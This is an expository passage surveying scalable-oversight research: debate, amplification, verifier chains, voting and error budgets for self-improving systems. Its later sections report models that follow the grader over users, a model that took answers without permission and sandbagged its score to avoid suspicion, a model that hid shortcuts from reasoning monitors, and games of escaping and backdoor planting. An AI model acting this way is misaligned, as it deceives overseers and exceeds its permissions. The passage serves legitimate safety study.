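Complexity theory describes how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems probably can't be solved in polynomial time.

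An interactive proof lets a polynomial-time verifier check the answers of a much more powerful prover that it does not trust. For example, suppose the verifier has to add up the values of a 100-variable polynomial f over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ terms, so it cannot do this alone. The prover claims the total is S and sends a polynomial g(x), which is supposed to be the total when the first variable is x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = S. It then picks a random number r, and the prover must justify g(r) in the same way, with 99 variables left. After 100 rounds, only one value of f remains, and the verifier calculates it directly.

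If S is wrong, g must be wrong too. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so at a random r the prover almost certainly has to defend another false claim. The last check then reveals the falsehood. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, almost every claim a judge might check is true.

A 1992 theorem shows that interactive proofs can handle exactly the problems in PSPACE. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proves that a polynomial-time judge can also solve every PSPACE problem by watching two debaters who play perfectly.

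Idealised amplification reaches PSPACE too, for the same reason it can solve the seating puzzle. A program with polynomial memory has at most 2^m possible states, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. To find the state after 2^m steps, H asks for the state after half of them, then asks the same question starting from that state. If all copies answer correctly, m rounds are enough. The ideal scheme can't go beyond PSPACE if H works in polynomial time, because a program can then work through a tree of polynomial depth one branch at a time, using only polynomial memory.

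Leike and colleagues draw a similar analogy for recursive reward modeling. Judging a single agent is like checking whether some x meets a condition. With an assistant, the user can judge claims of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, the condition holds", where y might be an objection to x. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every".

These results assume far more than real systems can provide. Perfect amplification needs exponentially many error-free answers to produce each final answer, and perfect debaters may need exponential time to find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can essentially trust only conclusions whose full argument the debaters could write out and check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a method in which the honest debater does little more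 work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and people make only a fixed number of judgements. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that its debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people could judge.

Interactive proofs are also hard to apply to human judgement. The verifier in the example could calculate the last value because it had a formula for f, but nobody has a formula for what a person will say about a contract. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden. The 1992 theorem does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, but the result about debate does. Another recent result shows that no single-prover method can work efficiently for all such computations. If the outcome depends on every answer from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all.

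Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose outcome stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One of their protocols needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, however many the full computation uses. It protects against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Robustness helps because a wrong outcome requires many wrong answers, so a few random checks are likely to find one. Stability helps in prover-estimator debate for much the same reason.

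### The limit of amplification is a fixed procedure

Christiano's 2016 essay describes what would happen if people amplified forever and training were perfect. The process starts with a model that does nothing, so the first amplified overseer is H working alone, a simple procedure that consults only H. The second consults H and the first, so we can describe it as a larger procedure that still consults only H. The same is true in every later round. Under mild assumptions, the sequence converges to a single procedure, which Christiano calls Ω. H and the method of amplification determine Ω completely.

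If a program could reproduce H's answers, amplification would be an automatic extension rule, and one fixed verifier could accept everything that any round certifies. A large enough team of copies of H could also work out, without any training, any answer that a finite number of perfect rounds produces. Like Milawa's extra levels, the trained models greatly reduce the work needed to get such answers.

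Christiano notes that no program can compute Ω. Like a verifier that may withdraw its verdicts, the sequence of rounds can eventually settle on the right answer about whether each program halts, but in general people cannot tell whether a given round's answer is final.

The argument assumes that H stays the same. If H reads a new measurement of how fast buses wear out before comparing transit designs again, the next round starts from a different H and may converge to a different limit. Any improvement is then only as reliable as the measurement.

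## What experiments on growing overseers have found

Researchers have run amplification and similar methods for only a few rounds and with imperfect training, so their experiments provide little evidence about Christiano's ideal limit. But the experiments can show whether an overseer becomes more accurate as it grows.

When a verifier agrees more and more with the model it trains, the verifier may be improving, the two may be learning the same mistake, or both. To tell, researchers need correct answers from outside the training loop.

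### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five algorithmic tasks, including the larger version of the seating puzzle, and compared it with ordinary training on correct answers. The amplified models never saw correct answers to the hard questions, yet they learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly. The tasks have exact answers, so this was a real gain in accuracy. But no person split the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can split them well.

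In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books. It summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could give feedback on a higher-level summary by reading only the summaries it was made from, without reading the book. To check the results, other people read the books and then rated the final summaries. Summaries written by people typically scored six out of seven. About 5% of the ratings for the model's summaries were six, and about 15% were five. Most of the model's summaries were clearly worse than human ones.

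Collin Burns and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. They trained a large model on answers from a smaller one and found that the larger model often did better than the smaller one, though not as well as a model trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, a chain in which each model taught a slightly larger one worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. Chaining helped only a little on language tasks and did not help models predict which answers people prefer.

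### Nested oversight in four games

If each model that passes inspection goes on to inspect a stronger one, every step has to succeed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would happen by treating each step as a game between a weaker model, the Guard, and a stronger one, the Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The table gives their estimates for overseeing a model 400 points above the first Guard.

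| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The models played only single steps. Engels and colleagues fitted a line to the results of each game to relate skill at the game to general ability. They then multiplied the predicted success rates of successive steps and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall rate.

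Whether extra steps help depends on the size of the Guard's advantage in the game. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Overseeing a model 400 points more able in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If neither side has an advantage, one step succeeds only 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

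The debate result is worse than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The trend was more encouraging, since more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On one of the four question sets, however, greater ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often as attackers only because more of their backdoors worked; the working backdoors were no harder to spot. Even the strongest attackers won barely half their games against the weakest inspectors, so the 10.0% estimate probably depends on extrapolating the trend lines to models stronger than those tested.

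The first three games are scored on facts, but in Wargames another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues also had to instruct the models to act as adversaries, and a model can role-play an escape much more easily than it can carry one out.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats a model as trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it, even though spotting a backdoor does not change the model that wrote it. Engels and colleagues trained no models between steps, so no overseer in their study became more accurate by growing. Where stronger Guards did better, they were more capable models to begin with.

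### A verifier that labels its successor's training data

The Chinese company DeepSeek has trained a verifier over several rounds (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). One model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, and another, the verifier, grades them. A proof scores 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. No exact rules exist for grading prose proofs, so the verifier had to learn from examples.

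DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs. The first verifier got more reward the closer its grades were to theirs. But on a flawed proof, it could get full reward for the right grade even if the fault it cited did not exist. The mathematicians therefore graded some of the verifier's written analyses too, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. After that, the verifier's reward also depended on the grade the meta-verifier gave its analysis.

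After this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores and had also supplied part of the reward, so the rise shows that the verifier came to agree more with the meta-verifier. The verifier may also have invented fewer faults, but confirming that would take new grades from experts.

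The verifier's grades then served as rewards for training the proof writer. As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples. At first, mathematicians labelled them with help from the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the analysis is valid.
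3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade pass the vote, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reported fault passes, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the training data.

Repeated checking works well for faults that the verifier detects at least occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, proofs with that fault will get full marks however often they are checked, and the next verifier will learn from them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, which suggests that such faults were not common.

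The evidence for the proof writer is stronger, because experts graded its contest proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. In these tests, the final model generated many proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. Its verdicts on these problems mostly matched the experts'. Its solutions to the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems it usually identified real gaps in its proofs.

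DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and DeepSeek had trained the proof writer to score well with it. None of these comparisons includes a system whose verifier stayed fixed after the first round, so they do not show how much of the success came from the verifier's growth.

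### Chains that filter out bad answers

In a chain of models, each student can pick up its teacher's mistakes and pass them on. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, try to prevent this by filtering the teacher's answers. A small neural network, the trust function, uses the teacher's internal activity at the end of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

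The chain of models for chess puzzles began with one of 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and ended with one of 14 billion. The table compares ways of training the largest model.

| What the largest model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest model's answers, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Chain of models, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| Official solutions | 40.0% |
| Smallest model's answers, filtered | 44.1% |
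| 8-billion-parameter model's answers, filtered | 46.1% |
| Chain of models, filtered | 48.2% |

Accuracy here measures how often the models' moves match official solutions, so the gains are real. Chaining added about four points with the filter but only one point without it.

Filtered answers from a weak teacher worked better than official solutions, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the smallest model's moves with official solutions, the largest student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but difficulty alone does not explain the result, since a random selection with the same mix of difficulties gave only 35.9%. A few of the teacher's "wrong" moves were also good alternatives to the official ones.

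The trust function in this chain still learned from puzzles with known solutions. A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on other sets, but trust functions became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved them to a different format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A chain that moved to a new kind of task would therefore probably need new examples with known answers.

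The filter mattered less in competition mathematics. Training on filtered answers from a teacher that solved only about 4% of the problems raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 26.0% for the teacher's unfiltered answers and 27.4% for correct answers.

### Verifiers trained together with the models they judge

DeepSeek trained its verifier and its proof writer in turn, while several projects in 2026 updated both models together. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), joint training reduced the verifier's total errors (false approvals and false rejections). With a frozen verifier, the problem-solving model improved for a while but ended up worse on all five benchmarks. Counting the verifier's errors requires knowing the correct answers, so the jointly trained verifier became more accurate by an outside standard.

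A fixed verifier's comments can still help a model improve if the reward comes from another source. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a verifier commented on a model's attempts, and the model revised them and earned a reward if its final answer was correct. The verifier stayed fixed during this stage. The model's accuracy after the last revision rose by 33% relative to its earlier level. Its first attempts, made before any comments, improved by about 30%, even though ordinary training had stopped helping. A bad comment could lead to a useless revision, but it could not make a wrong answer earn a reward.

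When a model's own verdicts supply the reward, it can raise its score by becoming more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a single model that writes answers and judges whether they meet each item on a checklist. The method averages several verdicts and trains the model on examples with known labels, but these steps were not enough to stop inflated scores, because changes that helped the model as a writer could still make it approve its own answers more often. The method therefore also penalizes the model for approving items that the answer fails.

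A verifier trained on correct labels may still not become more useful. *V₁* (2026) trains one model both to solve programming problems and to compare pairs of solutions. The model is rewarded for writing solutions that pass tests and for scoring solutions correctly. If its verifier training includes pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the model may start producing empty solutions, which are very easy to recognise as wrong. The verifier's accuracy would then rise only because its task had become easier. Measuring a growing verifier fairly therefore requires a fixed set of hard cases.

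*Sci-CoE* (2026) trains a solver and a verifier on science problems in two stages, the second without reference answers. That stage relies on consensus among solutions and checking strategies, and the paper reports that the solver and verifier improve each other. But consensus can also come from a shared mistake, so agreement is not enough to show that either has improved.

Repeated self-training can also change more than a model's accuracy. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks whether a self-improving model drifts from its original goals and constraints. It reports useful improvements with the constraints largely intact, though gains in truthfulness required larger compromises elsewhere. It predicts more drift without monitoring but makes this comparison only implicitly, so the results don't show how much the monitoring helped.

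### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

Training against a verifier can make its verdicts less informative even if the verifier stays the same. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever earns a high grade behave identically as long as the verifier rewards the intended behaviour, so tests that use the same verifier cannot distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, thousands in all. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. If both copies then write code in the style that their own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following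 the grader. Telling the model directly what the grader wants would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the instruction as a test.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to favour the grader, the users and the developer's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

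They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

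A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, respectively. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

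Teaching models to cheat on tests made them follow the grader more. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the grader's supposed preference changed coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before this teaching and 86 after. In Kimi K2.5, the average change rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a single project, done during a course, on a different model with different training, so it does not refute the result for o3, but it counts against assuming that all such training has the same effect.

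In a chain of overseers, an assistant might report flaws honestly only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. People could test it many times, find no problem and use it to judge the next model. If it then expected a different kind of grader, or none, the earlier tests would predict its behaviour poorly.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained a task's correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader that checked only the score would have missed both the cheating and the attempt to hide it.

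### Google's penalty on written reasoning

In the Claude Mythos case, the model's reasoning revealed what it was doing. Many developers monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer, since it can reveal a plan that the answer hides. Training can make this check unreliable too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

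*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts as before.

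Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

Google examined this model's solutions as well as its written reasoning, so it could see that the model was becoming less honest. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded the opposite. This case is one reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

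### How many rounds, and on which tasks

Milawa's checker was extended ten times, each time with a proof. The chains of trained overseers are shorter. DeepSeek's system went through at least three rounds, and only the last two used no human labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess chain used at most five model sizes, which allows four links. Engels and colleagues calculated the results of up to 20 steps but had models play only one step at a time. Verifiers trained jointly with other models change many times, but these changes are small adjustments within a single training run, not a series of ever stronger overseers.

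Most of the tasks also had answers that a program or an answer key could check, such as chess moves, multiple-choice questions and code with tests. Researchers could therefore measure accuracy directly, but they did not strictly need a growing overseer. The book summaries and DeepSeek's prose proofs were closer to the tasks that would require one, and human readers and mathematicians provided the outside check. None of these experiments measured an overseer over many rounds on questions like the choice between two transit designs, where experts may disagree about the right answer.

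## How errors accumulate over many extensions, and what bounds them

Researchers have so far built chains of trained overseers with only a few links, so we have to calculate what might happen over 50 or 500. Suppose each extension step has an independent 1% chance of adding a bad rule. The chance that the first 50 steps are all sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 100 steps it is 37%, and for 500 it is below 1%.

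Even if the risks are not independent, the chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate risks, which is 50% for 50 steps averaging 1% each. Steps that rest on proof, like Milawa's switches to new checkers, add almost nothing to this sum if the first level is sound.

### How much error each version inherits

An overseer that is occasionally wrong can still be useful if its error rate stays low across versions. As a simple model, suppose each version inherits a fraction a of its predecessor's error rate and adds b of its own. If a is below 1, the error rate settles at b/(1 − a), where each step removes as much error as it adds. If a is 1 or more, the error rate keeps growing.

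The table shows some invented cases that start from an error-free version, with b = 1%.

| Fraction inherited (a) | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 98.3% | no limit |

This model is only an illustration, since real error rates cannot exceed 100% and a and b would vary from step to step. But it suggests that short experiments can mislead. After three steps, the error rates for a = 0.9 and a = 1.1 differ by only 0.6 percentage points, but over many more steps the first levels off while the second rises until the verifier is wrong about almost everything.

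Amplification can make *a* much larger than 1. If H splits a question into ten subquestions and needs all ten answers to be right, assistants that are wrong 1% of the time will make the final answer wrong almost 10% of the time. If the next round needs ten answers that are each wrong that often, it will be wrong about 63% of the time.

Outside data can keep *a* below 1, as it does in generative models trained partly on their own output. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn in each generation from a mixture of real data and the previous model's output. If a share α of the mixture is real and each generation adds a drift of *d*, the paper's bound on the accumulated drift after *i* generations is proportional to *d*·(1 − (1 − α)^*i*)/α. This is the model above with *a* = 1 − α and *b* = *d*. With 10% real data, the bound never exceeds ten generations'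 worth of drift. As the real share approaches zero, the bound grows in proportion to the number of generations. The real data can be the same in every generation, as long as they come from outside the loop.

Correct answers from outside can help an overseer in the same way, by letting people find and remove its inherited mistakes. If an audit removed a fifth of the inherited error at each step, a would fall from 1.1 to 0.88, and the error rate would settle at about 8%. An independent checker can also catch inherited mistakes, as nanoda did with bugs in Lean's kernel. Comparing each version only with the one before it is less helpful. If each version may be one point worse than its predecessor, then after 20 approvals the latest version can be 20 points worse than the first. Medical device regulators also worry about this kind of gradual decline.

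Rollback, or returning to an earlier version after someone discovers a mistake, also removes inherited errors, but it can't fix mistakes that nobody notices. Users of a faulty proof checker can repair it and recheck their stored proofs. If a faulty overseer has graded training data, developers have to go back to the model they had before that training and repeat the later steps. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions MOSS, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own source code. MOSS can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

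### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining several overseers into a more reliable group. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines having an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million, and wants to combine several copies of himself into a group that has this urge on only one day in a billion.

Majority voting is the simplest method. If three independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. If all three fail together on 5% of questions and otherwise err independently, with each still wrong 10% of the time overall, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Voting raises the error rate on questions that most judges get wrong. If three independent judges are each wrong 60% of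 the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

AI judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The majority was actually right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

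A standard formula estimates that k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges.

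More capable judges may share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, so if their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, because the models made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

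Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three frontier models alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting method. Reliability amplification therefore also depends on correct answers from outside.

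Voting on each subquestion reduces errors more than voting on the final answer. Suppose again that H needs ten correct subanswers and that each is wrong 1% of the time. If three independent teams each answer the whole question and then vote, the result is wrong about 2.6% of the time. If three assistants vote on each subquestion instead, using the same total number of subanswers, the final answer is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

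*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, solved the puzzle without a mistake. For each move, MAKER asked a language model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For p = 99%, the expected number of mistakes in the whole puzzle is about one when k = 3 and about 0.01 when k = 4.

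MAKER works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong move is the most likely, collecting more votes makes it more likely to win. To reduce shared mistakes, the system discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format. Voting is also harder when many different answers are good, because three assistants may, for example, propose three sensible transit systems and never produce a majority.

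*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a broader pattern in which cross-checking reduces the error rate at each layer until it is close to zero. Its model does not cover general debate between AI systems, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Spreading an error budget over endless steps

An error budget is a cap on the total probability of wrongly accepting something over all extension steps. With a budget of 5% and 50 steps, each step can have a risk of 0.1%. In an endless chain, any constant risk per step would eventually exceed the budget, so the risk allowed at each step has to shrink as the chain grows.

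One solution is to give step k a share of 1/[k(k + 1)] of the budget, so that the first three steps get a half, a sixth and a twelfth. Each share equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the first n shares add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is always less than 1. With a budget of 5%, the first step is allowed a risk of 2.5%, the tenth about 0.045% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. As before, the steps need not be independent.

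### Statistical Gödel machines

A Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, but these proofs are very hard to find for complex learning systems. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. Before each test, the system freezes the proposed change and sets aside a share of the budget for that attempt, which it uses up even if the change fails. It then compares the old and new versions on freshly drawn examples.

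One form of the test works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The system starts with one dollar and bets, say, 20% of its money on each example. If the new version's score minus the old version's is X, which is between −1 and 1, the money is multiplied by 1 + 0.2X. If the new version is no better on average, the money is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches M dollars is at most 1/M. If the test's share of the error budget is 2.5%, the system accepts the change once it has 40 dollars. It can check its total after every example without weakening the guarantee.

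Wu and colleagues add up these risks and conclude that the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most the budget. The system may use all its earlier results to choose the next change, but it must test that change on new random draws.

In one experiment, the system adjusted a method for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When it screened changes quickly on eight examples, it accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the full test, it accepted none but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. However, testing each change at an ordinary 5% level, without an overall error budget, also let through no harmful changes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the full test.

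In simulations with other kinds of changes, the budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and it also made the system miss some real improvements. In a short run with an image classifier, the system accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It rejected the next change, whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on new draws.

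Later attempts need more evidence because their shares of the budget are smaller. Suppose a change raises the average score by one percentage point and we want a 90% chance of accepting it. With a budget of 5%, a simple test of this kind needs at most about 240,000 examples at the first attempt and 500,000 at the hundredth.

If the evidence from any one attempt can favour "better" over "no better" by at most a fixed factor C, the expected total number of acceptances is at most the budget times C, so the system will eventually stop accepting changes. But C can be as large as 2⁵¹² for 512 yes-or-no results, so this bound doesn't show when the system will stop. The system can avoid the limit altogether by gathering more evidence in later attempts.

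The system must not be able to rewrite the test, the budget records or the rules for access to test data. The verifier is therefore fixed, and only the system it judges grows. Replacing the verifier requires a separate argument.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses this kind of test in an agent that also influences the data and evaluations it learns from. Sengupta calls it an "open conjecture" whether the guarantees still hold in that setting. A 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues shows that repeated retraining settles down if each change to the model shifts the data only slightly, a condition much like a < 1. But the model can settle in a bad state. Sengupta's agent solved four or five more of 52 software tasks with the full set of methods than without it, but those runs left out the statistical test for changes to the agent's program because it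 took too long.

Even a valid test may measure the wrong thing. Cai and colleagues study agents that rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model, usually to correct failures. These changes can make an agent fail tasks it used to complete. Their rule therefore accepts a change only if the gain on failed tasks exceeds the largest loss it allows on the others, plus measurement error. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks and the rule allows the average score on the rest to change by up to two points. A two-point drop on those tasks would lower the overall score by 1.6 points, so the gain on failed tasks must add more than 1.6 points to the overall score, plus measurement error.

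If the error budget covers the whole run, the guaranteed gains add up. But people have to refresh the reference data after each change, and near a perfect score no possible gain is large enough to satisfy the rule. Measuring each candidate's actual losses allows further progress, though smaller gains can take more and more testing to confirm.

A system that keeps learning from the same limited data can also become so flexible that it fits every training example without learning anything about new ones. For example, a classifier based on polynomials of degree d can match any yes-or-no labels on d + 1 points, so it can fit all its training examples perfectly if it can keep raising d. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that standard learning guarantees survive self-modification exactly when there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of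 everything the system could become. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps flexibility below a cap.

### How many good changes a cautious gate can accept

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded and still accept safe changes forever. Scrivens requires that the gate's chances of accepting a change if it is unsafe add up to a finite total over all steps, and that its chances of accepting a change if it is safe add up to an infinite total.

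These requirements conflict if safe and unsafe changes can look alike. A gate that accepts unsafe changes with probability δ accepts safe ones with probability at most C·δ^β, where β is below 1 and both constants depend on how much the two kinds overlap. For example, if the gate judges changes by a score that follows a bell curve for each kind, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average, the bound holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.7. If δ is 0.01/n² at step n, the gate's probabilities of accepting safe changes add up to less than 0.5 over all steps, so we would expect it to accept fewer than one change even in an endless run of safe proposals.

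The theorem applies if the risk falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, as the schedule 1/[k(k + 1)] does. It doesn't cover slower schedules whose sum is still finite, such as 1/(n·ln² n). Under these schedules, the best possible gate may accept infinitely many safe changes, although they become very rare.

If the scores of safe and unsafe changes each follow a bell curve, Scrivens shows that the expected number of safe changes a gate accepts over N steps is at most exactly N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ). B is the sum of the chances of accepting unsafe changes, Δ is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For a million steps with B = 1 and Δ = 1, B/N is one in a million, so Φ⁻¹(B/N) is −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and about 87 millionths of the curve lie below that point. The gate therefore accepts at most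 about 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a rival gate that never accepts an unsafe one.

The figure of 500,000 comes from assuming that the rival gate accepts half of all safe changes. Both figures assume that all million proposals are safe. B = 1 is a loose limit. If all the proposals were unsafe, the first gate would accept one on average, and would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one if its errors were independent.

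The figure of 87 also depends heavily on Δ. With Δ = 3 the maximum is about 40,000, and with Δ = 5 it is about 600,000, more than the rival accepts. Better evidence increases Δ, and 25 independent measurements of each change would raise it from 1 to 5. In practice, it may take many more. Scrivens cites measured values of 0.06 to 0.09 for three physical systems, and raising these to 5 would take at least 3,000 independent measurements per change.

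The rival gate is sound by definition, so anyone who builds one has to show that it is sound. Scrivens's example is a gate for a controller that steers around obstacles. Suppose the controller's path stays at least two metres from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios, and a parameter change of size s moves the path by at most 10·s metres. Then every change smaller than 0.2 is safe in those scenarios. This argument requires a verified starting system, a correct value for the factor of 10, and a complete list of scenarios.

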